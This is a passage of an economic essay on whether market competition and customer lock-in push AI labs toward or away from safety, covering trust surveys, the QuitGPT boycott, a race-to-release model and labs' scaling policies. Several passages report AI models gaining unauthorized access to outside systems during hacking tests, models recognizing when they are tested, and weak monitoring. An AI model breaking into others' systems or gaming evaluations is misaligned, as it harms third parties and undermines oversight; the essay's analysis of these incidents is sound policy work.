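Zou also asked people to rank AI companies by how much they trusted them. Of the 592 who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher. Claude beat Gemini by 66% to 34%, and ChatGPT beat Gemini by 60% to 40%. Yet only 7% of respondents used Claude as their main assistant, so its lead in trust had not brought it a lead in users.

One reason may be that the people Claude would need to win over trust it less than its users do. Among those who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the figures were 54% and about 78%. Users of the two products therefore trust them about equally, and the difference is mostly among people who don't use them.

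Zou concludes that a challenger has to earn trust through use, while OpenAI and Google can rely on famous names. This would hurt a safer newcomer if switching costs kept people from trying it, but trying a second assistant is easy and most people have done so. A simpler explanation is that people who already trusted Claude were the ones who signed up. As Zou acknowledges, a one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to give free subscriptions to a random group of non-users and see whether their trust rose.

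It's unclear what users learn about safety from using a product. A gardener whose assistant has drafted good price quotes for a year has learned that it is polite and usually right, which may be why she trusts it, but she hasn't learned from using it who can read her conversations.

Customers often don't know even the facts that companies publish. Roughly 60% of users don't know whether their assistant trains on their conversations, though they could look it up. In Zou's analysis, knowing the policy was associated with using 0.34 more of five protective tools, such as temporary chats and memory controls, while an extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. Some of the link between knowledge and tool use may run the other way, since people setting up privacy controls are likely to come across the policy. Older users were just as concerned as younger ones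 but only about half as likely to know the policy.

### Safety that buyers cannot check

Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repair is a common example. A driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part that the garage charged for.

An assistant is partly a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge some of its qualities even after using it. The gardener can see immediately whether a draft is friendly, and she will find out within weeks if a quote left out the cost of delivery. But she may never learn whether a lab employee read her questions about her father's dementia, and she has even less chance of learning that the same model helped a stranger break into a hospital's computers. If customers can't tell whether a lab has taken the precautions it advertises, a lab that pays for them can't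 charge more than one that only advertises them.

Sometimes even the lab that makes an assistant doesn't know about a safety failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, none of which a subscriber could have noticed by using Claude. All four happened during tests of hacking ability. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 records of Claude's work, but the scan missed some records, including those of the fourth case, which happened in January. Anthropic found that case in August while assembling files for outside evaluators. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other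 case as serious.

Public ratings are supposed to help buyers by having specialists check the assistants for them. Tech and Social Cohesion describes three. ImpactBench tests how models help or harm people's well-being, and KORA ranks them on child safety. Tech Against Terrorism ran a counter-terrorism test on more than 130 models, and three in five failed. The first two mostly concern the assistant's users, while the third concerns people a user might harm. All three rate the models' behaviour, so a good score doesn't show who can read stored conversations or how well a lab protects its models from theft.

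Loss of control is harder to rate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the model to do well on the tests. A ranking based on these scores could reward the lab that best prepared its model for the tests.

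Expert reviews of Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026 show that even specialists find it difficult to judge how safe a model is. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined the company's argument that there was little risk of catastrophe from models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and they did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. Examples left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A customer who had read all the published evidence would therefore have come away with too favourable an impression.

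This review was brief and based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR had much more access for a second project, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but added that the models of July might already have crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

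Customers can still learn from such reviews which labs let outside experts in and whether those experts are free to publish unfavourable conclusions. But a lab that reveals its problems may look worse than one that reveals nothing, especially to customers who see only the headlines.

### The QuitGPT boycott

In early 2026 many people left an assistant over a dispute about how the American military could use AI, rather than over price or quality. Anthropic was then the only AI developer with models in the military's classified systems, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026). It wanted its contract to rule out domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon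 moved to designate the company a supply chain risk.

Hours after Anthropic lost its contract on Friday 27 February, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Calls to cancel ChatGPT spread on social media under names such as QuitGPT, and the next day Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store rankings. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the "quitGPT" Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers, according to its operator, and that a Reddit post urging people to cancel received 30,000 upvotes. Neither number measures lost customers, because following an account or upvoting a post takes little effort and doesn't require having used ChatGPT.

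Independent estimates from the app data firm Sensor Tower are more useful. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% between that Friday and Saturday. Over the first four days, they averaged 200% above the previous month's level. Claude's American downloads grew by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and on 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% and then 25% on the same two days, so some of the new users were paying.

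ChatGPT's audience, however, hardly shrank. Its daily users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday, but some of that was probably the normal weekend dip, and the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Uninstalls can rise by a large percentage without removing many users, because so few people delete an app on a normal day. If one user in a thousand normally deletes it each day, four days at three times that rate would remove twelve users in a thousand, eight more than usual, or 0.8% of the total.

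If that extra 0.8% of ChatGPT's mobile audience had all moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by almost half, because ChatGPT's was about 60 times as large at the time. A boycott of this size gives a small challenger a strong reason to be seen as the more principled lab, but gives the market leader much less reason to fear losing customers. Claude had also just introduced memory import, which made switching easier and may also have helped it gain users.

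The surge in downloads soon slowed, but Claude's share of American users kept rising until July. The boycott can explain only part of that growth. The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) found that consumer spending on Claude began rising sharply around the end of 2025. According to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*, paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, rising fastest from late January through February. Nearly all of that period came before OpenAI's deal, but the press was already covering Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, and Anthropic was also releasing new products.

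ChatGPT remained far ahead in absolute terms. Egan and colleagues found that 2.4% of American consumers paid for an OpenAI product in April, while 0.5% paid for an Anthropic one. ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users worldwide at the end of May, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. In *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*, Pearl (2026) mentions the Pentagon deal in connection with ChatGPT's falling market share, but that share had been falling for months before the deal.

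The protest may have affected OpenAI's conduct more than its user numbers. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said it would amend the contract to bar domestic surveillance of Americans. Staff objected as well as customers, and it's hard to know whose objections mattered most.

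The boycott is the clearest case so far of consumers acting on third-party safety, because the limits in dispute would mainly protect people whom the military might watch or target. But Axios notes that people also cited as a reason a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump. The difference between the labs may also have been smaller than it looked, since Axios reports that OpenAI's deal contained red lines similar to Anthropic's.

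Taking sides was also unusually easy because one lab had publicly refused a contract and its main rival had accepted one within hours. Customers didn't need to read a risk report to choose between them. Most decisions about third-party safety are much less visible to customers. If a lab cut a month of testing before a release, its users would see only that the new model arrived sooner.

### What companies and governments pay for

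Companies should be better than consumers at judging safety, because they can afford specialists and can demand answers before they sign. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers, and thinks the consumer market is where customers know too little and many of the risks fall on others. But it based its analysis on desk research and dozens of confidential interviews, and didn't measure what decides real purchases.

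Surveys suggest that companies care about security, since trust is among their reasons for preferring established suppliers and for running several agent platforms at once. But the surveys don't show how much companies would pay for security. Axios links Claude's rising popularity with companies to product launches aimed at fast business adoption. A choice experiment with purchasing managers, like Zou's with consumers, could show how much more they would pay for a supplier with better security, and whether they would pay anything for safeguards against misuse by others.

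The difference matters because a company's security review mostly protects the company. When the nursery with the trade assistant considers a new lab, it asks whether one customer could see another's prices, whether the lab's staff can read orders and how often the service fails. It has no commercial reason to ask whether the same model would help a stranger design a biological weapon. A lab with excellent data security could pass every such review even if its protection against misuse were weak.

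Agents bring the interests of buyers and the public closer together. If the nursery's agent ignored its spending limit, or broke into a supplier's system to check stock, the nursery would bear the losses and might be sued. It therefore has a reason to pay for a model that stays within its instructions, and such a model is also safer for others. This incentive is strongest for failures that are common enough for buyers to notice. It is weaker for a rare disaster, because a nursery worth $5 million can't lose more than $5 million, even if its agent does $500 million of damage.

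The type of customer a lab depends on may influence which safety work is profitable. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue and about 20% of Anthropic's at the start of 2026. On these figures, Anthropic has more to gain from satisfying corporate security departments, and OpenAI from satisfying individual subscribers. Neither type of customer has much reason to pay for protecting third parties. CNAS suggests that clearer legal liability, insurance and government purchasing could create demand for that protection.

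A government can also use its purchasing power against safety limits. Ten days before Anthropic lost its contract, a senior Pentagon official told Axios (2026) that the department would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand". The department was threatening a designation that would require anyone who wanted to do business with the military to cut ties with Anthropic. A company with defence contracts could thus have had to drop Anthropic because Anthropic had insisted on limits that protect other people. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation.

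Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed the clash among safety measures that he said had been very costly to the company commercially. Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the measures had substantial costs but thinks that other considerations compelled Anthropic to take several of them. Amodei also has an interest in stressing the sacrifice. But if the clash was a commercial loss, the subscribers who came to Claude that spring did not make up for the government business Anthropic lost.

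## Does the chance to win lasting customers make labs release too early?

An early launch, like a low first-year price, can win a lab customers who will later find it hard to switch, but it leaves less time for testing. In May 2026, Choi and colleagues published a mathematical model of when the advantages of going first, including switching costs, lead labs to release AI systems they would have done better to test.

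### One lab deciding alone

Suppose a single lab has developed a system and has two periods in which to sell it. The system is unsafe with probability λ (lambda). A safe system earns a profit of 1 in each period, and all other amounts are measured in units of that profit. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe as soon as the lab releases it, and the lab then pays its liability, L, and withdraws the system.

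The lab can instead spend the first period testing. A safe system always passes, and an unsafe one fails with probability β (beta), the test's accuracy. The second period has weight δ (delta) relative to the first.

With L = 4, λ = 0.25, β = 0.8 and δ = 1, a lab that releases at once has a 75% chance of earning 1 twice and a 25% chance of losing 4, for an expected payoff of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.50. If it tests first, it can earn 1 only once, but an unsafe system passes the test only one time in five. The expected payoff is then 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.55, so the lab waits.

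The lab in this model would release at once if its test caught fewer than 75% of unsafe systems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that testing before release has become less reliable because AI models more often recognize when they are being tested. Less reliable tests make any release riskier, and in this model they also give the lab less reason to wait for the results.

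### What a rival changes

The next case has two labs with equally good systems. When both systems are on sale, the labs split the market, the profit and any liability equally. But if only one lab releases in the first period and its system proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market after the other arrives. At k = 0.5, an early launch brings no lasting advantage. If the early lab signs up every customer, 60% of them are tied to it, and the other 40% later divide evenly between the two labs, k is 0.8.

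Assume for now that the two systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and that the test catches 90% of unsafe systems. A single lab would test before releasing, since testing is worth 0.65 to it and releasing at once is worth 0.50.

With a rival and k = 0.8, a lab that releases alone expects 0.75 × 1.8 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.35. The lab that waited learns from its rival's experience whether the technology is safe, so it never causes a catastrophe, but it gets only a fifth of the market and expects 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. Each lab expects 0.25 if both release at once and 0.28 if both test. Releasing is therefore better for each lab, whether its rival tests (0.35 against 0.28) or releases (0.25 against 0.15). Both end up with 0.25 when they could have had 0.28, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

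Other values of k and β lead to different outcomes. The middle columns give what each lab expects to earn:

| Test accuracy (β) | Early lab's share (k) | Both release | Both test | Releases alone | Waits alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Both release: race to the bottom |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.23 | Both release or both test: fear of missing out |
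| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Both test: no distortion |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Both release, and both prefer it |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.34 | Both test: too little entry |

When k is 0.69, each lab wants to do whatever the other does. If a lab expects its rival to test, testing yields 0.28 and releasing yields 0.27, so it tests. If it expects its rival to release, releasing yields 0.25 and testing yields 0.23, so it releases. A rumour about a rival's launch date could therefore be enough to end testing at both labs. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and they find that such cases greatly widen the range of conditions under which a race can happen.

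The opposite problem, too little entry, arises when the test is weaker (k = 0.55). Both labs would earn more by releasing immediately than by testing, because a release shows whether the technology is safe. But each prefers to let the other take that risk and learn from the result, so neither releases first.

The best outcome for the labs may not be the best for the public. Suppose customers gain 1 whenever the labs earn 1, and a catastrophe does 12 in total harm to society, of which the labs pay 4. With the weaker test, society's expected gain is 0 if both labs release immediately and 0.42 if both test. When k is 0.8, both labs release, which is better for them but worse for the public, whereas when k is 0.55 they both test, and the public benefits even though the labs would do better if both released. Choi and colleagues would correct this by setting liability equal to the total harm divided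 by one plus the customers' gain. In this example liability would be 6, and both labs would test even with k at 0.8.

With the better test, a race begins at a k of about 0.71, which means that roughly 41% of the early lab's customers are tied to it. If lock-in were the only reason that the leading labs keep 20% to 45% of their paying subscribers for a year, k would be between 0.60 and about 0.73, mostly below the level at which a race is certain. The other numbers in the example are invented, so the example can't establish whether the real market is in a race, but it does suggest that a race could start even when most customers are free to leave.

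### Why similar technology makes a race likelier

The leading labs build their systems with similar methods, so a flaw in one may well be present in another. To see how this affects release timing, suppose tests are perfect and k is 0.9. An early lead then helps a lab only if both systems are safe, because otherwise at most one is on sale in the second period and there is no competition.

If the two systems use identical technology, they are either both safe or both unsafe, and the probability that both are safe is 0.75. If their risks are independent, that probability is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. When both systems are safe, a lab that releases first gains an extra 0.4 of the market, so its expected gain is 0.30 with identical technology and 0.225 with independent technology. Releasing alone without a test has an expected loss of 0.25. The gain exceeds this loss only with identical technology,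 so labs with identical technology race whatever they expect of each other, while labs with independent technology race only if each fears that the other will.

When labs' technologies are more similar, each lab also learns more from a rival's experience, which encourages it to wait. If tests are poor and the lab that enters early keeps little extra market share, greater similarity generally leads to too little entry instead.

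### What the model leaves out

Choi and colleagues assume that a lab can withdraw an unsafe system and stop the harm. If the harm continued into the second period and the single lab had to pay for it again, releasing at once would be worth −0.50 instead of 0.50. So a lab that had to pay for irreversible harm would be far more careful than the model predicts. But liability does little to deter labs from risking harms larger than they could pay for, such as a loss of control over AI.

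The model has only two labs and two periods, so it can't show how a third competitor or a long series of releases would change the result. The labs are also identical and don't choose how much to spend on safety. Choi and colleagues leave that choice to future work.

A more serious gap, for the question of lock-in, is that both labs in the model start with no customers. Most releases today put a new AI model into an assistant that people already use. A lab with many locked-in customers loses few of them by launching a month late, and a challenger that launches a month early can win only people who haven't settled on an assistant or are willing to switch. The model's incentive to release early was probably strongest when ChatGPT was new. It may be strong again for agents, since few people have yet spent months teaching one to do tasks for them.

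The early lab's advantage has sources besides lock-in. Choi and colleagues include the data that a lab collects from its users, and the help that its best AI gives its own researchers in building the next one. A lab gets that help whether or not it sells the AI, so a lab that cared only about its research lead could train quickly and release slowly. This offers a rough way to tell that motive apart from the desire to win lasting customers.

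### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to look for dangers in new AI models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with the six months OpenAI allowed for GPT-4 in 2023, and quotes a tester who called the change reckless. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the latest model being tested was o3, and that the sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

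This fits the model's basic prediction, because OpenAI had few serious competitors when it tested GPT-4 and several when it tested o3. However, testing time is an imperfect measure of care, because software can now run in a day some tests that once took people weeks. Still, the testers also complained of having too few resources.

The reports name OpenAI's rivals but not what OpenAI feared losing to them. It had more than new customers to lose, since many of o3's likely users already had ChatGPT. A late release might have led some of them to switch to Gemini. It might also have worried investors, who valued the company at $300 billion, or researchers choosing where to work. Fear of any of these losses would have led to the same short tests.

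By August 2026, OpenAI had slowed some of its work. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and another, Astra, appeared to be nearing a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and says the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI was also using about a fifth as much computing power for monitoring as for the work being monitored. These measures mostly concern safety during training, so they don't show that testers now get more time before a release.

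In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Choi and colleagues' model allows for such a pause, which is hard to explain if labs always race. In their race example with k at 0.8, raising the probability that the system is unsafe from 25% to 30% is enough to make each lab prefer to wait, whatever its rival does. An alarming incident could easily change a lab's estimate by that much, and could change a rival's too if their technology is similar. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

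### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. An April 2025 update added that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, now that its models were approaching the framework's most serious thresholds.

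OpenAI's clause refers to risk, not customers, and one argument for it has nothing to do with market share. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's system, withholding the same help prevents less harm. But the clause would also keep OpenAI from losing business to a less careful competitor, and outsiders could not tell which reason had led OpenAI to use it. Its conditions are stricter than a purely commercial clause would need, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

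Anthropic made a larger change. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy AI models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause development if it fell short. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this promise with a mixture of plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead where doing so would be dangerous.

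Version 3.4, in force since July, was still the current one when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what it will do in three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
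| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close contest with a careless rival. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, but it doesn't promise one.

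In the model's terms, Anthropic has promised to wait if it is alone or if its rivals are careful. If labs race only because they fear missing out, believable promises like this from both labs could keep both testing. Such promises could help even in a full race, if each lab could respond to the other's release within weeks. A lab that broke its promise would then earn close to 0.25 instead of 0.35, and so would do worse than the 0.28 it gets when both labs wait. The promises work only if labs can see how careful their rivals are, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

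The commitments may already apply. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, which the policy also uses to define "highly capable". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and doesn't think its newest released model meets the threshold. Anthropic, which has investors as well as customers to satisfy, included the judgement in a prospectus for selling shares to the public.

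Anthropic attributes the February change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

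The desire for a research lead explains this change better than the desire for lasting customers. The old promise covered training as well as release, and a lab worried only about signing up customers would have had most reason to drop the part about release. The two motives are connected, though, because a lab that stops training will soon have nothing new to sell, and because revenue pays for research. The businesses that provide most of Anthropic's revenue could also be slow to leave. Still, Anthropic does not mention keeping customers in the policy or in its public explanations.

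A lab's internal forecasts would be better evidence. If its managers had estimated how many customers a month's delay would lose, and how many of those would still be gone a year later, their estimates would show whether lock-in influenced the decision. Without such records, lock-in remains a plausible reason for early releases, but there is much stronger evidence for rivalry in general.

### The cost of an early scandal

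Lock-in could also make labs more careful, since a lab that expects to keep its customers for years has more to lose from a disaster in its first months. Choi and colleagues' model leaves this out. In it, an unsafe system earns nothing in the second period whether or not there is a catastrophe, so a catastrophe destroys no future business. In the single-lab example, caring more about the future can even make the lab release sooner. If δ rises above 1.25, the lab releases at once, because a release reveals for certain whether the system is safe and there is more to gain later from knowing.

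Suppose a catastrophe also put customers off the lab's later, safe products, costing it the equivalent of one period's profit from the whole market. Adding this loss to the liability, L, raises it from 4 to 5 in the race example. A lab that releases alone now expects 0.10, compared with about 0.26 for each lab if both test. If its rival has already released, it expects 0.13 by following and 0.15 by waiting. Both labs therefore test, so in this example a fairly modest expected loss of future customers is enough to end the race.

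But stronger lock-in also raises k. If k rises to 0.9 while L stays at 5, a lab whose rival releases expects 0.13 if it follows and 0.08 if it waits, so the fear of missing out again gives it a reason to release. Lock-in also weakens the punishment for a scandal, because customers are less likely to leave. A gardener who would lose a year of planting plans and price lists by switching may stay with her assistant after a scandal that would have sent a new user elsewhere. ChatGPT's audience, for example, hardly shrank during the QuitGPT boycott.

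The threat is probably more serious when a lab is still trying to win customers, especially companies whose security staff can refuse a new supplier. The threat also depends on someone discovering the failure, and Anthropic did not notice a January break-in by one of its models until August.

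## Do firms with captive customers spend more or less on safety?

After a release, a lab must still decide how much to spend on protecting its users and everyone else. Economists have argued both that captive customers let a firm neglect quality and that the profits from those customers give it a reason to be careful. Other industries provide some evidence for both views.

### Why captive customers might get less

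Suppose leaving her assistant would cost the gardener the equivalent of $12 a month, and the lab that makes it starts letting contractors read conversations. Users in Zou's survey valued freedom from human review at $11.20 a month. If the gardener is typical, she stays, because leaving would cost her 80 cents a month more than putting up with the contractors. Lock-in therefore lets the lab gain from the reviews even if they are worth only $1 a month per user to it, much less than the $11.20 she loses.

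The lab can't keep doing this, because the gardener now has only 80 cents of slack. She would leave if the lab also raised its price by $1 or began training on her conversations. Someone who uses the assistant mainly for highly sensitive matters, and values freedom from review at $15.24, would leave as soon as the contractors arrived. All of this assumes users find out about the contractors.

The economist Michael Spence identified a different problem in 1975. A firm with market power that charges everyone the same price tends to choose the quality that suits the customers it is most likely to lose, because only they respond to a small change. Suppose a lab earns $10 a month from each user, and a privacy safeguard would cost it $2 per user. Half of the users are casual and value the safeguard at $1, while the other half confide in the assistant and value it at $6. The safeguard is worth more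 than it costs, since users value it at $3.50 on average. But the casual users were only just willing to pay the old price, so they will accept a rise of no more than $1. Adding the safeguard would lose the lab $1 per user, so the lab leaves it out.

The people who have confided the most in an assistant probably also have the most to lose by leaving, so Spence's argument suggests that labs will provide too little privacy. A lab could avoid the problem by selling the safeguard in a separate, more expensive plan. If casual users cared more about privacy than the others, the same reasoning would lead the lab to provide too much protection.

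Neither argument says much about third-party safety, which few customers would leave over anyway.

### Why secure profits might pay for more

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a firm keeps its promises about quality when the future profit from returning customers is worth more than what it could save by cheating them. A firm that only just covers its costs has no such profit to lose. Lock-in provides that profit, but it also makes customers less likely to leave if the firm breaks its promises.

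A simple calculation combines these two effects. Suppose a lab raises its price by half of its customers' switching cost and leaves the other half as slack. Then a newspaper reveals that the lab has misled them about privacy. How much customers mind is spread evenly from not at all to as much as they would mind paying an extra $20 a month. Customers leave if this amount exceeds the slack.

| Switching cost per month | Extra profit per customer | Share who leave | Monthly profit lost per original customer |
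|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 100% | $0 |
| $10 | $5 | 75% | $3.75 |
| $20 | $10 | 50% | $5.00 |
| $30 | $15 | 25% | $3.75 |
| $40 | $20 | 0% | $0 |

On these invented figures, the lab has the most to lose when its customers are moderately locked in. With no lock-in, all the customers leave, but they weren't bringing in any extra profit, and with very strong lock-in, none leave. Each of the leading labs loses more than half of its paying subscribers within a year, so the market may be nearer the top of the table, where lock-in is weak. If so, somewhat stronger lock-in would make labs more careful, but only about failures that become public and that customers care about.

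A version of the argument from banking doesn't depend on customers leaving. In a 1990 study of American banks, Michael Keeley found that those with more market power held more capital against losses and took fewer risks. Legal limits on competition made a banking licence valuable, and the owners would lose it if the bank failed. As competition grew, licences lost value and owners had less reason to be careful. Government deposit insurance gave most depositors little reason to watch the banks, so the owners' fear of losing the licence was an important restraint.

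The owners of a lab would also lose a valuable business in a disaster that destroyed the company, even if no customer had ever cared about the risk. Secure profits could therefore improve safety for third parties too. But this incentive applies only to disasters that would ruin the lab, and a lab might easily survive the news that its assistant had helped a stranger attack a hospital.

Secure profits also let a lab afford slower, more careful work. A lab that earns $5 a month above its costs from each of ten million users has $600 million a year that it could spend on testing. It could also spend that money on advertising or computing power, so safety benefits only if someone in charge chooses to fund it.

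### A supplier and its competing clients

Many of a lab's customers are companies that build its model into their own services. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses who pays for safety in this arrangement. Suppose ten competing nurseries use one lab's model for their trade assistants. When an assistant promises a delivery date that the nursery can't meet, the nursery has to pay refunds and its reputation suffers. The lab can train the model to make fewer such mistakes, and each nursery can train it further on its own data.

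In Tsoy's model, the lab decides how much to invest in safety before it bargains with each client over the fee. The clients then do their own safety work and compete for customers. Suppose another round of safety training would cost the lab $6,000 and save each of its ten nursery clients $1,000. The total gain would be $10,000, so the training is worth doing. But if the lab's bargaining power lets it capture only 40% of that gain through higher fees, the training would earn it $4,000, so it skips the training. The nurseries would be willing to cover the missing $2,000 between them, but each negotiates alone, after the lab has decided.

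If the lab had more bargaining power and could capture 70% of the gain, it would earn $7,000 and do the training. In Tsoy's model, the supplier's investment never falls as its bargaining power rises, which supports the view that powerful suppliers can afford to be careful.

However, the extra investment may not make the final product any safer, because each client adds only enough safety work of its own to reach the level it wants. Suppose every nursery wants 100 units of safety. If the lab raises its contribution from 30 units to 50, each nursery cuts its own from 70 to 50, and users get the same protection as before. The nurseries save money, but safety rises only if the lab provides more than 100 units.

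The clients themselves spend more on safety than would maximize the joint profit of the whole chain. A nursery whose assistant makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes sales from the other nine, so part of its gain comes at their expense. Suppose the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and the cost of accidents halves each time safety work doubles. Tsoy's formulas then imply that two competing firms would each aim for about 15% more safety than the level that maximizes joint profit, and ten firms would each aim for twice that level.

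Yet each of the ten firms aims for only about two thirds as much safety as each firm would if there were only two. With more competitors, a firm has a stronger incentive to outdo its rivals, but the effect of having fewer sales to protect is larger. Competition among clients can therefore produce more safety than the industry would like and still leave customers with less than they would get from fewer firms.

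Tsoy also sketches what happens when clients can choose among several suppliers but find it costly to switch. Being able to switch lowers the fees clients pay but leaves safety unchanged. Suppose a deal between the lab and a nursery is worth $100 to them jointly, and the lab gets 40% of whatever they bargain over. With no rival supplier, the lab gets $40. If the nursery could get $30 of value from a rival, only $70 is left to bargain over, and the lab gets $28. Safety work that adds $10 to the value of the deal would raise the lab's fee by $4 in either case, so the lab has the same incentive to do it.

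This result assumes that the rival's offer stays the same whatever the lab does and that the fees still cover the lab's costs. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk and considers only ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data, such as bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot. In the main version of the model, the lab cares about these errors because its clients pay for them, but it has no reason to prevent misuse by strangers, which costs the clients nothing.

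### Emissions tests in New York and Chile

Vehicle testing is a better guide to third-party safety, because the driver wants her car to pass and other people breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete by charging less. Most also repair cars, which brings in far more money than testing. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

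Each extra competitor within a fifth of a mile raised a station's pass rate by between 0.07 and 0.12 percentage points, from an average of 93%. At the lower figure, each extra competitor led stations to pass about one in every hundred cars they would otherwise have failed. The number of nearby competitors made no difference at stations that test only their own organization's vehicles, and it had little effect on newer cars, whose tests are harder to manipulate. Stations in their first year responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

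Competition also had no clear effect on the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. This is the closest the study comes to testing lock-in. It suggests that stations can be strict with customers who will come back anyway, but the evidence is weak because owners of luxury cars differ from other drivers in many other ways.

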